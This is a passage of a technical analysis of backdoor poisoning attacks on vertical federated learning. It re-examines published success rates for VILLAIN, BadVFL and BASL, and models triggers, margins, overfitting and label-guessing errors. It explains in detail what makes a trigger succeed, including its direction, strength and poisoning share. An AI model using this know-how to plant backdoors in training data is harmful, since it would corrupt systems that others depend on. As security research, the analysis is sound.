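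Zhao and colleagues ran a more informative test on CIFAR-10, using two-party systems in which one party is honest and the attacker supplies half of the top model's input. VILLAIN succeeded 9.99 percent of the time, no better than a useless trigger, and BadVFL succeeded 15.49 percent of the time. Both had scored above 99 percent when Liu and colleagues gave the attacker all the features. One honest party may be enough to stop these two methods, although the two groups also used different models and training settings. BASL, however, scored higher with an honest party present. It reached 88.04 percent in the tests of Zhao and colleagues but only 15.84 percent in the two-party test of Liu and colleagues, where it had no honest party to overcome.

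That low figure for BASL is hard to reconcile with the method's design. If the attacker is the only passive party and always replaces its embedding with the same trigger vector, the top model receives identical input for every test sample and must give them all the same label. Each run's success rate would then be either 0 or 100 percent, so the runs could not average 15.84 percent with a spread of only ±1.54. The version that Liu and colleagues ran must therefore have varied its trigger between samples or kept part of the original embedding. Its two-party success rates on the four image datasets (70, 62, 16 and 10 percent) fall in the same order as the attacker's label inference rates (72, 59, 22 and 18 percent), so wrong label guesses may have limited the attack.

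For VILLAIN, however, the label inference rates, taken at face value, would rule out wrong guesses as the reason the attack failed with more parties. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's rate was almost the same with four passive parties (21.3 percent) as in the two-party setting (21.6 percent), yet the mASR was 7.85 percent in the former and 99.35 percent in the latter. On CINIC-10, the attacker guessed slightly worse in the two-party setting, where VILLAIN worked, than in the larger system, where it failed.

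However, these results are hard to take at face value. In the two-party test on CIFAR-10, the model gave the target label to 99.17 percent of the training photographs that VILLAIN had manipulated. If only a fifth of those photographs had belonged to the target class, clean-label training would have taught the model to associate the trigger mostly with other labels, and it could hardly have given the target label so often. Either the attacker recognised the target class much better than its overall rate suggests, or the experiment used something other than plain clean-label poisoning. The share of correct labels among the poisoned samples would settle this, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

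BadVFL succeeded with two parties but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 50 percent, compared with about 75 percent under the other methods, and on CINIC-10 it was 38 percent instead of about 61. A model that makes so many errors may often give the target label even without a trigger. On CIFAR-10, this cannot fully explain the reported success rate of 100 percent, because even if every error had been the target label, only about 56 percent of non-target images would have received that label without a trigger. But a backdoor should also leave ordinary predictions intact, and this one reduced the model's accuracy by a third. With four passive parties, BadVFL left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, as one would expect if the poisoning had little effect.

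### Why Criteo looks different

Criteo seems to be the exception, since every trigger succeeded about 99.9 percent of the time there, even with three passive parties. The class balance gives a rough idea of how often the model would have predicted the target label without the trigger.

*BarsCTR* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of click-prediction models, reports that the online advertising dataset Criteo has about 46 million rows, of which 26 percent are clicks. A model that always predicts "no click" would therefore be right 74 percent of the time, not far below the accuracy of about 77.5 percent that Liu and colleagues report.

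Suppose that their data had this balance and that the target label was "no click". The tBIR was about 99.8 percent, so the model gave nearly all the unclicked advertisements their correct label. Let $r$ be the share of clicked advertisements that it also labelled correctly. Then

$$0.74 \times 0.998 + 0.26 \times r = 0.775$$

which gives an $r$ of about 0.14. The model would label the other 86 percent of clicked advertisements "no click" with no trigger present, so even a perfect trigger could raise the rate by only 14 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, because the tBIR comes from training data and the accuracy from test data.

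The figures make it unlikely that the target label was "click". If it were, the model would have to find 99.8 percent of the clicks while wrongly labelling only about 30 percent of the non-clicks. That would require an AUC of about 0.85 or more. AUC, a standard score for click prediction, is the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. Zhu and colleagues tuned 24 models on Criteo, and the best AUC was 0.815. Their models included DeepFM, the type that Liu and colleagues used for their bottom models.

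The accuracy figures raise a stronger suspicion, that the Criteo models learned to answer "no click" for every row. If so, a trigger could not have changed their predictions. Across all four attacks and both settings, average accuracy on Criteo stayed between 77.46 and 77.55 percent, and the spread between runs was never more than ±0.05. On CIFAR-10, accuracy differed by about ten points between the two settings for most of the methods. A model that gives every row the same label would produce the stability seen on Criteo, because its accuracy is always the share of that label in the data. Liu and colleagues do not state the class balance of their Criteo sample. Zhu and colleagues complain that studies often make their own selections from the dataset, so non-clicks could have made up 77.5 percent of the sample instead of 74.

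Results on NUSWIDE, another two-class dataset, add to the doubt. A useless trigger would score 50 percent there under the averaging that Zhao and colleagues use. VILLAIN scored 55.27 percent and BadVFL 49.86 percent, although both had looked nearly perfect on Criteo. BASL reached 82.04 percent and several other attacks exceeded 90 percent, so triggers can work on two-class data with honest parties present.

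A simple test would be to repeat the Criteo experiment with "click" as the target label. With a model that almost always predicts "no click", a useless trigger would have a success rate near zero, so a high rate would be real evidence of a backdoor.

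## How could differences between training and test embeddings outweigh a trigger?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference between training and test embeddings may be larger than the change a small trigger makes. This leaves open which embeddings to compare and why a large difference would favour the true label over the target label. A simple model of the final decision makes both questions precise. It also implies, surprisingly, that ordinary overfitting should make a fixed trigger more successful on test data.

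### Three kinds of difference

Suppose again that the target label is "airplane". The attacker has added the trigger to training photographs of airplanes and wants the model to label test photographs of dogs "airplane". The embedding of a test photograph of a dog differs from that of a training photograph of an airplane for three reasons.

Sample variation is the ordinary difference between photographs of the same class. Photographs of dogs, for example, differ in pose, colour and background, and their embeddings differ as a result. This variation occurs in both the training and test sets, so it cannot explain why a trigger would work on training images but fail on test images.

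A training-test shift is a systematic difference between the embeddings of dog images in the training set and those in the test set. It can come from a change in the data, for example if an insurer's new applicants are younger than the customers in its training set. Liu and colleagues took their training and test images from the same collections, so overfitting is the more likely cause in their experiments. Training fitted the bottom models' parameters to the training images, so the models may separate those images into classes more cleanly than new ones.

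Class mismatch is the difference between the airplane images that had the trigger in training and the dog images that have it at test time. It would be just as large if the attacker added the trigger to dog images from the training set.

Strictly, only the training-test shift fits Liu and colleagues' explanation. But the distance between poisoned training embeddings and triggered test embeddings would include all three differences. Class mismatch would probably account for much of that distance, because training pushes the bottom models to separate the classes.

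### When a trigger changes the prediction

A linear top model gives each label $c$ a score $s_c = w_c \cdot e + b_c$, where $e$ is the combined embedding, $w_c$ is a vector of weights and $b_c$ is a constant. It predicts the label with the highest score. Liu and colleagues describe their top model as a fully connected network applied to the combined embeddings. That network would be linear in this sense if it had only one layer.

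For a photograph of a dog, let the margin $m$ be the lead of the true label over the target label:

$$m = s_{\text{dog}} - s_{\text{airplane}}$$

The attacker adds a trigger $d$ to the embedding. The trigger has zeros in the positions that belong to other parties. With $w = w_{\text{airplane}} - w_{\text{dog}}$, it raises the score for "airplane" relative to "dog" by the gain

$$g = w \cdot d$$

"Airplane" scores higher than "dog" when $g > m$. With ten labels, it must also score higher than the other eight, so this condition gives an upper limit on success. Because the model is linear, the gain is the same for every training and test photograph.

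The margins do vary. If they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the success rate is

$$\Pr(m < g) = \Phi\left(\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The no-trigger rate is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$.

The normal distribution is a common assumption. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (Hwang, Hur and Kim, 2026) uses it for test margins to study classes with very few training samples. Its model includes a noise term whose variance is larger for classes with fewer training samples, so margins vary more for rare classes.

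In the next table, $\sigma$ is 1 and the gain is 2. Airplanes in the training set have a mean margin of −4, because the model already scores "airplane" higher for them. Dogs in the training set have a mean margin of 4, and overfitting reduces this to 3.5 for dogs in the test set.

| Samples | Mean margin | Labelled "airplane" without the trigger | Labelled "airplane" with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
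| Training airplanes | −4 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| Training dogs | 4 | below 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Test dogs | 3.5 | 0.02% | 6.7% |

Within the training set, the success rate is almost 100 percent on airplanes but 2.3 percent on dogs. Class mismatch alone therefore reproduces the pattern that Liu and colleagues found on MNIST, where rBIR was above 99 percent and success on test data was close to zero. The training-test shift raises the success rate from 2.3 to 6.7 percent.

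More severe overfitting would raise the trigger's success rate further. If the mean margin of test dogs were only 1, the same trigger would succeed 84 percent of the time. The model would label 16 percent of test dogs "airplane" without any trigger, so the trigger would account for the remaining 68 percentage points.

### What overfitting does to the margins

Real networks do treat training and test samples differently. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured how tightly embeddings cluster around their class mean. They divided the average squared distance from the class mean by the spread of the class means, so a value near zero indicates compact, well-separated clusters. They trained several standard networks on five image datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and continued training after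 the networks made no errors on the training set.

The training embeddings often gathered almost into single points, a pattern known as neural collapse. The test embeddings stayed much more scattered for every combination of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images reduced this difference in scatter, because the test embeddings became less scattered and the training embeddings more so.

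A theoretical result also supports this. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much the within-class variance of the training embeddings can differ from that of the whole population. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training samples in the class, so four times as many samples halve the bound.

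Hui and colleagues used large networks that took whole images as input, and trained them for far longer than it took to fit the data. Liu and colleagues' bottom models were smaller and fitted the photographs less closely. On CIFAR-10 with four passive parties, the models correctly labelled 74 to 79 percent of the training photographs in the target class and about 65 percent of all test photographs. The comparison is rough because the training figures cover one class and the test figure covers all ten, but it suggests moderate overfitting and smaller margins on test data.

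On MNIST, the corresponding figures are about 98 and 96 percent, which leaves little room for a shift. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, for well-separated data, one form of training produces both nearly collapsed training embeddings and a test error that approaches zero as the training set grows, so tight training clusters need not mean poor results on new samples. A shift is therefore least convincing as an explanation on MNIST, even though the published figures for that dataset look most like a trigger that was learned in training and then failed.

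Greater scatter among test embeddings can also widen the distribution of margins, leaving more dogs with margins small enough for the trigger to overcome. If $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 1.5 while the mean margin stays at 4, a trigger with a gain of 2 succeeds on 9.1 percent of dogs instead of 2.3 percent. If the mean margin also falls to 3.5, the rate is 15.9 percent.

By contrast, a trigger that already works on most training dogs becomes less reliable as the distribution widens. With a gain of 6 and a mean margin of 4, it succeeds 97.7 percent of the time when $\sigma$ is 1 and 84.1 percent when $\sigma$ is 2. But as long as the gain exceeds the mean margin, the success rate stays above 50 percent however wide the distribution becomes, so extra scatter cannot reduce it to the near-zero levels that Liu and colleagues observed.

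### How a shift could still defeat a trigger

If $\sigma$ stays at 1, the gain minus the mean margin must drop by four standard deviations for success to fall from 97.7 percent on training dogs to 2.3 percent on test dogs. This happens if the mean margin rises from 4 to 8 or the gain falls from 6 to 2.

If the margins rose, the model would be separating new dogs from airplanes better than it separates the dogs it trained on. This could happen if the data changed, for example if the test photographs were much clearer. Overfitting is unlikely to cause it, and the accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 and MNIST suggest that the margins fall instead.

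The gain cannot fall in a linear model, but it can in a nonlinear one. Suppose the top model contains a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum $z$ of the embedding's elements and outputs

$$\max(0,\ z - 5)$$

A larger output raises the score for "airplane". The trigger adds 3 to $z$ on both training and test dogs. On training dogs, it raises $z$ from 4 to 7, which raises the output from 0 to 2. On test dogs, it raises $z$ from 2 to 5, but the output stays at 0, so the trigger has no effect on the prediction.

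This example shows one way the explanation that Liu and colleagues propose could work. The shift does not have to be larger than the change the trigger makes. Here the shift in $z$ is 2, while the trigger adds 3. The trigger fails if the shift moves the embeddings into a region where the top model no longer responds to it.

Class mismatch can similarly reduce the gain. A nonlinear model might respond to the trigger only when airplane features are also present, because the trigger always appeared with them during training. The trigger would then fail on both training and test images of dogs, whereas in the hidden-unit example it fails only on the test images.

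A shift would also affect the three older methods at different points. BadVFL changes the attacker's raw features, so both the bottom model and the top model can weaken the trigger on new samples. VILLAIN adds its pattern after the bottom model, so only the top model's response can vary.

In BASL, as its inventors describe it, the attacker sends the same trigger vector in training and at test time, so a shift in the attacker's ordinary embeddings cannot matter. Only the honest parties' embeddings could still differ between training and test. Liu and colleagues offer one explanation for all three methods, but it would have to work differently for each.

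Researchers comparing training dogs with test dogs can learn more by recording the top model's scores as well as its predictions. They can calculate each margin from the scores without the trigger, and each gain from how much the scores change when the trigger is added. Success rates alone are less informative, because triggers with gains of 0 and 2 would both look like failures when the mean margin is 4.

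### Why comparing lengths misleads

In a high-dimensional space, comparing the length of the trigger with the distance between training and test embeddings can be a badly misleading way to test the explanation.

On MNIST, each party's embedding has 196 numbers. Suppose that each number varies independently within a class, with a standard deviation of 1. A typical embedding then lies about $\sqrt{196} = 14$ from its class mean, and two embeddings from the same class lie about 20 apart. A trigger of length 3 looks negligible by comparison.

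However, the decision depends only on the component of the embedding along $w$. If $w$ has length 1, that component has a standard deviation of just 1, because most of the variation is in other directions. A trigger of length 3 that points along $w$ has a gain of 3, which is three standard deviations of that component. With a mean margin of 2, the trigger raises the rate of "airplane" predictions from 2.3 to 84 percent.

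A trigger of the same length in a random direction would have a component along $w$ of only about 3/14, or 0.21. Even if that component favoured the target label, the trigger would hardly change the predictions and would succeed only 3.7 percent of the time, whereas the first trigger nearly always works.

The same reasoning applies to a shift. If all the test embeddings moved a distance of 7 in a random direction, the shift would be more than twice as long as the trigger, but it would typically change the margins by only 0.5 and would be as likely to reduce them as to raise them.

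Research on random noise supports this argument. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that when the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt{D}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary to change a prediction, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. That factor is 14 for the MNIST embeddings and 32 for the CIFAR-10 embeddings, which have 1,024 dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a worked example in which a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the change it tolerates in the worst direction.

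Real embeddings do not vary independently, and a shift caused by overfitting is unlikely to be random. Training increases the margins of training samples more than those of new samples. The difference between training and test embeddings therefore has a component along $w$ that points towards the decision boundary, which helps the trigger.

VILLAIN's trigger repeats two positive values followed by two negative ones, a pattern with no particular relation to the weights before training. Successful poisoning changes the weights so that $w \cdot d$ becomes large, so the trigger's direction is no longer random relative to them. The length of $d$ may stay the same, so it doesn't show whether the model has learned the trigger.

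### How training determines the gain

The margin model takes the gain as given. Two mathematical studies analyse how poisoning produces the gain, but both assume that the attacker can change training labels.

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study classification into two classes, where the input may be an embedding. With probability $\rho$, the attacker adds a fixed trigger $d$ to a training sample and gives it the target label, whatever its true class. They assume that the density of clean samples falls with distance from the class mean, and that triggered test samples follow the same distribution as the poisoned training samples.

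Let $r_{\text{mix}}$ be the model's expected loss on new samples from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and $r_{\text{trig}}$ its expected loss on triggered samples, for which the target label counts as correct. For absolute error, their upper limit has the form

$$r_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(r_{\text{mix}} + C\,h\big(\lVert d \rVert / 4\big)\Big)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The function $h(r)$ is the probability that a clean sample lies at least $r$ from its class mean in the direction of the trigger, taking whichever class has the larger probability. The result requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the class means, measured in the trigger's direction.

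Because of the factor $1/\rho$, the first term grows as the poisoning share shrinks. If $r_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.001, the first term allows a loss of up to 0.1 on triggered samples when the attacker poisons 1 percent of the data, but only 0.01 at 10 percent. A model can do well on the whole mixture while doing badly on a small poisoned part of it. But poisoning too large a share damages performance on clean data.

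The term with $h$ measures overlap. If many clean samples lie as far out as the trigger pushes the poisoned ones, the model cannot reliably tell them apart. More training data can reduce $r_{\text{mix}}$ but not the overlap. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the loss that depends on how many clean samples lie where the trigger moves the poisoned ones, so the problem does not come only from how they derived the upper limit.

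The upper limit is loose for small triggers. If clean data is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, $h$ is 45 percent for a trigger of length 3 and 0.3 percent for one of length 12. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing at length 3. In the margin model, however, a well-aligned trigger of that length can often succeed, so a trigger may work even when the formula doesn't guarantee it.

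For normally distributed data, Wang and colleagues show that a trigger of a given length works best in the direction where clean samples vary least. They call an attack successful if the losses on clean and triggered data both shrink as fast as the loss of an unpoisoned model. For this, the trigger's length must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 samples raises the required length by only about 25 percent. If clean data does not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction can succeed.

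A simulation with two-dimensional data tested the role of direction. The class means differed along one axis, which had a variance of 3, and the other axis had a variance of 0.5. The poisoned model made the fewest errors on triggered samples when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. The trigger's size should therefore be compared with the variation in its own direction rather than with the total distance between embeddings.

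However, their theory barely covers the proposed training-test shift. It assumes that the data and the trigger stay the same, so it accounts for overfitting only through the model's loss on new samples. It also leaves out class mismatch, because the attacker poisons samples from both classes.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the training trigger while keeping the test trigger fixed. It studies a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The data again has two classes, normally distributed with opposite means and the same covariance. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples, so errors caused by limited data do not disappear. The attacker takes a share $\rho$ of the training set, all from the non-target class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and changes the labels to the target.

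If the test trigger has strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$, the success rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $h_v$ is the average weight that the trained model puts on the trigger's direction, and $h_c$ measures how well the model's weights align with the real difference between the classes. This is the margin model again, with a gain of $\alpha_{\text{test}} h_v$ and a mean margin of $h_c$. For a model trained with squared error, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, Flynn and colleagues derive the approximation

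$$h_v \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + D\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are positive numbers that do not depend on $\alpha$. The weight on the trigger rises until $\alpha = \sqrt{B/D}$ and then falls. A very weak training trigger gives the model little to learn from. With a very strong one, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned samples, so the model has no reason to learn a larger one. According to the formula, a training trigger four times as strong as the best value and one a quarter as strong both give 47 percent of the maximum weight.

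Stronger training triggers also raise $h_c$, because the poisoned samples interfere less with learning the real classes. The attack therefore faces larger margins while its gain falls. A larger poisoning share increases the weight on a weak trigger but can reduce the weight on a strong one.

Backdoor success also peaked at an intermediate training strength in a deep network. Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on airplane and automobile images from CIFAR-10, with a trigger in a two-by-two-pixel corner patch. They tried 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 in training, kept the test strength at 0.5 and averaged the results over 25 runs.

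They also trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the real images and on artificial, normally distributed data with the same means and covariance. The results were very similar, which supports using normal margins for linear models. For these images, they calculated that noise from limited training data made up about 20 percent of the variance in the model's output on test samples. In the margin model, this noise increases $\sigma$, which moves every success rate closer to 50 percent without systematically favouring the true label.

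The peak depends on using different trigger strengths in training and testing. If both strengths equal $\alpha$, the formula for squared error gives a gain of

$$\alpha h_v \approx \frac{A\alpha^2}{B + D\alpha^2}$$

which rises steadily towards $A/D$ and has no peak. An overly strong training trigger could therefore help explain the failures of VILLAIN, BadVFL and BASL only if the test trigger was weaker.

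Both theories assume relabelling, so they fit horizontal learning better than vertical learning. But they describe one learner that trains on all the data, whereas in horizontal learning a server repeatedly averages models from many participants. The formulas do not include the effect of this averaging on the gain.

In vertical learning, the attacker controls only part of the combined embedding, and its wrong guesses may spread the trigger over several classes. The bottom models keep changing during training, so the variation in a given direction is not fixed by the data. Most experiments also use ten classes instead of two. The exact thresholds and the position of the peak therefore do not apply here, but the comparison between gain and margin still does, provided researchers measure the gain separately for each sample when the top model is nonlinear.

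Relabelling matters most for the size of the gain. Without it, the model can fit the poisoned airplanes using their ordinary features and leave the gain close to zero. The trigger would then fail on both training and test dogs, even if their embeddings had the same distribution.

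## Was the trigger learned in the first place?

A difference between training and test data can explain a failed trigger only if the trigger worked on the training data. In clean-label poisoning it may not have, because the model can fit the poisoned samples from their ordinary features, and the attacker may guess wrong and put the trigger on samples with labels other than the target.

### Samples that the model can fit without the trigger

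In the linear model of the previous section, the trigger $d$ raises the score for "airplane" by $w_{\text{airplane}} \cdot d$. This number starts near zero, and training has to build it up. Let $P$ be the probability that the model currently gives to "airplane" for a poisoned photograph of an airplane, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With cross-entropy loss, the trigger's presence in that photograph adds

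$$\eta\,(1-P)\,\lVert d \rVert^2$$

to the number in one step. If the wings and the sky have already brought $P$ to 0.98, the factor $1-P$ is only 0.02. For a photograph of a dog that an attacker has relabelled "airplane", $P$ might start at 0.01, which makes the factor 0.99, about fifty times as large.

Clean-label poisoning therefore has most of its effect early in training, before the model recognises airplanes, and on airplanes that the model keeps getting wrong. A dishonest passive party cannot easily use the early period, because it needs a partly trained model to guess the labels. Bai and colleagues, for example, delay part of VILLAIN's label guessing until after the first several passes through the data, since training is still unstable during those passes.

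Xuan and colleagues measured how much the ordinary features matter. In two-party systems where each party held half of every image, they added a trigger to samples the attacker had identified as target samples. When they left the attacker's other features alone, the attack success rate was 46 percent on CIFAR-10 and 44 percent on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. When they first replaced those features with ones from randomly chosen samples, so that the features no longer indicated the target label, the success rates were 95 and 93 percent.

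Both versions used the same kind of trigger and the same test images, so a difference between training and test photographs cannot explain the gap of almost 50 points. Part of the gap may come from a smaller class mismatch, because the replacement made the poisoned training samples more like triggered test samples, in which the attacker's features also belong to another class. Either way, plain clean-label poisoning was weak because of what the model learned in training.

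An ASR of 46 percent is far above the 10 percent or less that a useless trigger would score on ten classes. Ordinary features weakened the backdoor in these tests but didn't remove it, so they don't by themselves explain success rates near zero. Plain poisoning's score of about 63 percent on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, is harder to interpret because a useless trigger would score 50 percent if the count included all test reviews.

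Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach the same diagnosis in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*. They report that triggers "tend to be ignored and under-fitted" because the model learns the original features instead. An under-fitted trigger is one the model has not learned well even on its training data, which is the opposite of the overfitting discussed in the previous section.

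### What wrong guesses do

Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to 100 training photographs, 95 of which are airplanes. Before the model uses the trigger, it classifies 80 percent of the photographs in each class correctly, so it is right about 76 of the 95 airplanes and 4 of the 5 other photographs. If it then answered "airplane" whenever the trigger was present, it would correct its 19 errors on airplanes but misclassify the 4 other photographs it had classified correctly. The next table compares this case with one in which only 55 of the 100 photographs are airplanes.

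| Airplanes among the 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 19 | 4 | 15 fewer |
| 55 | 11 | 36 | 25 more |

In general, if a share $p$ of the triggered samples are true targets and the model's accuracy is $a$, the switch changes the share of right answers by

$$p(1-a) - (1-p)a = p - a$$

Always following the trigger reduces training errors only if the attacker's guesses are right more often than the model's own answers. The model usually becomes more accurate on its training data as training continues, so the attacker's guesses must also become more accurate for the trigger to help.

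The trigger still carries some information in the case with 55 airplanes. If the 45 wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the trigger is on 55 airplanes and 5 dogs. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training photographs, so the trigger is eleven times as common among airplanes as among dogs. With 95 airplanes, it is 171 times as common. A model that gave the trigger exactly this much weight would label a triggered dog "airplane" only if the dog's other features favoured "dog" by less than 11 to 1 in the first case or 171 to 1 in the second. With 10 airplanes among the 100, as random guessing would produce, the trigger is equally common in every class and carries no information.

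The example suggests that a trigger on a non-target sample harms the attack, because each such sample is a counterexample to the rule the attacker wants the model to learn. Bai and colleagues' term for such a trigger, "nugatory", means only that it achieves nothing.

Their experiments come close to testing wrong guesses directly. They combined VILLAIN's trigger with four methods of guessing labels, in systems with two participants. Their label inference accuracy is $p$, the share of samples guessed to be targets that really are targets. All figures in the table are percentages.

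| Guessing method | CIFAR-10: correct guesses | CIFAR-10: ASR | CINIC-10: correct guesses | CINIC-10: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPLoit | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Fu, passive version | 68.1 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| Fu, active version | 76.4 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| VILLAIN's own | 96.1 | 98.7 | 93.2 | 99.6 |

The trigger did little or nothing when fewer than a fifth of the guesses were right, and it usually worked when about two thirds were right. The accuracy of the guesses may not explain the whole difference, because the guessing methods may also select different kinds of target samples, and some methods interfere with training more than others.

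The middle rows also show that the $p - a$ rule is too strict. The models were about 77 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, yet the trigger succeeded 79 percent of the time with only 68 percent of the guesses right. One possible reason is that the wrong guesses are concentrated in a few classes. If the images an attacker mistakes for airplanes are mostly birds and ships, most counterexamples come from those two classes. The model could then learn to ignore the trigger on those two classes and still follow it on the other seven.

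This would fit what Xuan and colleagues found. When their target label was "cat", the attacker mistook a few dogs for cats, and they judged that such errors had little influence on the attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ASR fell as they added layers to the top model. They attribute this to more wrong guesses, because their method compares gradients, which are harder to interpret in a deeper network. A deeper top model might also respond differently to the trigger itself, so this test does not isolate the effect of the guesses.

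A backdoor can fail even when the attacker's guesses are accurate. Bai and colleagues also tested a simpler trigger that overwrites part of the embedding with fixed values instead of adding to it. With the same 96 percent of guesses right on CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 24 percent of the time. They suspected that backdoors can overfit, meaning that a model might respond to the trigger only in its exact training form or only on the samples that carried it. VILLAIN therefore varies its trigger slightly during training, while the simpler trigger stays fixed. But the two triggers also differ in form, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much overfitting contributed.

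Underfitting and overfitting can look identical in the usual figures, but removing the trigger from the poisoned airplanes can help tell them apart. Removing it hardly changes the predictions if the model underfitted the trigger, but can change many of them if the model overfitted it.

Wrong guesses are the simplest explanation for why VILLAIN failed on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. With four passive parties, at most about 28 percent of the poisoned photographs belonged to the target class, and the mASR was 7.9 percent. When Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN, their own method, with four participants on the same dataset, 91 percent of the guesses were right and the ASR was 98.6 percent. The two groups used different networks and settings, but Liu and colleagues' result resembles the ExPLoit row in the table.

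The guesses may have been so much worse because Liu and colleagues did not use VILLAIN's own guessing method. On each dataset, they report almost the same label inference rate for all four attacks, including their own attack. On MNIST, for example, the four rates lie between 54.5 and 55.2 percent. Different guessing methods would be unlikely to agree so closely, so they may have used the same method for every attack.

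### Estimating the trigger's effect on training data

The published rates also allow an estimate of how well the trigger worked on training samples outside the target class. Let $q$ be the share of triggered non-target training samples that the model gives the target label. The manipulated samples consist of a share $p$ of target samples and a share $1-p$ of others, so

$$\text{mBIR} = p \cdot \text{rBIR} + (1-p) \cdot q$$

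This makes mBIR a weighted average of rBIR and $q$, and an average always lies between the numbers it combines. If rBIR is higher than mBIR, then $q$ cannot be higher than mBIR, whatever the value of $p$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{\text{mBIR} - p \cdot \text{rBIR}}{1-p}$$

As $p$ rises from zero, $q$ falls from mBIR and reaches zero when $p$ equals mBIR/rBIR, the upper limit on correct guesses derived earlier.

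The next table applies this to VILLAIN's average results for several possible values of $p$. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the published rates rule out that value of $p$.

| Experiment | $q$ if $p=0$ (the upper limit) | $q$ if $p=20$ | $q$ if $p=50$ | $q$ if $p=75$ | mASR on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four passive parties | 20.5 | 7.6 | – | – | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, two-party setting | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
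| MNIST, four passive parties | 75.2 | 69.1 | 50.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

On CIFAR-10 with four passive parties, the model gave the target label to at most about 20 percent of the triggered training photographs from other classes. It would have given some of them that label without a trigger, especially if the attacker had picked photographs that resembled the target class. The trigger's weakness in training is enough to explain its low success on test data. The corresponding upper limits are 39 percent for BadVFL and 14 percent for BASL.

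In the two-party setting, $q$ is close to 99 percent for any plausible $p$ up to about 90 percent, and the trigger also succeeded on 99 percent of the manipulated test images. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN therefore failed on both training and test data with four passive parties and worked on both with one.

The two-party figures are hard to reconcile with plain clean-label poisoning unless the attacker's guesses were much more accurate than its label inference rate suggests. If almost all the guesses were correct, there would be too few wrongly chosen photographs for the averages to constrain $q$ much.

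On MNIST, the upper limit of 75 percent doesn't show whether the model learned the trigger, because that depends on the unreported value of $p$. If half of the poisoned digits were true targets, the model gave the target label to 51 percent of the others in training, but to only 1.9 percent of the manipulated digits on test data. That would be strong evidence that the trigger worked in training and then failed to transfer. If three quarters were true targets, the training figure is 2.3 percent, about the same as on test data.

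Liu and colleagues' interpretation points towards the higher value of $p$. They attribute the low mBIR on MNIST to many of the poisoned samples not being target samples. If these wrong guesses account for the whole shortfall, the model was not giving those digits the target label, so the trigger had already failed on them in training. A difference between training and test data would then explain little of the low mBIR.

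These estimates are rough because the rates are averages with wide spreads. VILLAIN's mBIR on CIFAR-10, for example, is 20.49 ± 14.62 percent, so $q$ may have been much higher in one run than in another. There may have been only two or three runs, since two of the published success rates have a spread about 1.41 times the mean. An attack that scored above zero in only one run would produce that ratio with either two or three runs, depending on the formula for the spread.

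Using the label inference rate as $p$ would also be a mistake. For BASL on CIFAR-10, the label inference rate is 21.4 percent and rBIR is 94.3 percent. The true targets alone would then contribute 20.2 points to mBIR, but mBIR is only 13.7. Either the share of true targets among the poisoned samples was lower than the label inference rate, or averaging over very different runs has distorted the relation between the figures.

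The equation also assumes that mBIR counts every manipulated sample with the target label, including those from other classes. If it counts only correct predictions, mBIR equals $p \cdot \text{rBIR}$ and contains no information about $q$.

A low $q$ does not quite prove that the trigger was weak in general, because the model was trained on these samples with both the trigger and their true labels, and it may have memorised them as exceptions. To rule this out, researchers would have to take other non-target training images that never carried the trigger and add it after training.

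### Conditions for success on new samples

In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) study when a clean-label trigger is guaranteed to work on new samples. They consider ordinary training, in which one learner has all the data. The attacker adds a trigger $T(x)$, which may vary by sample, to a share $\alpha$ of the training samples in the target class.

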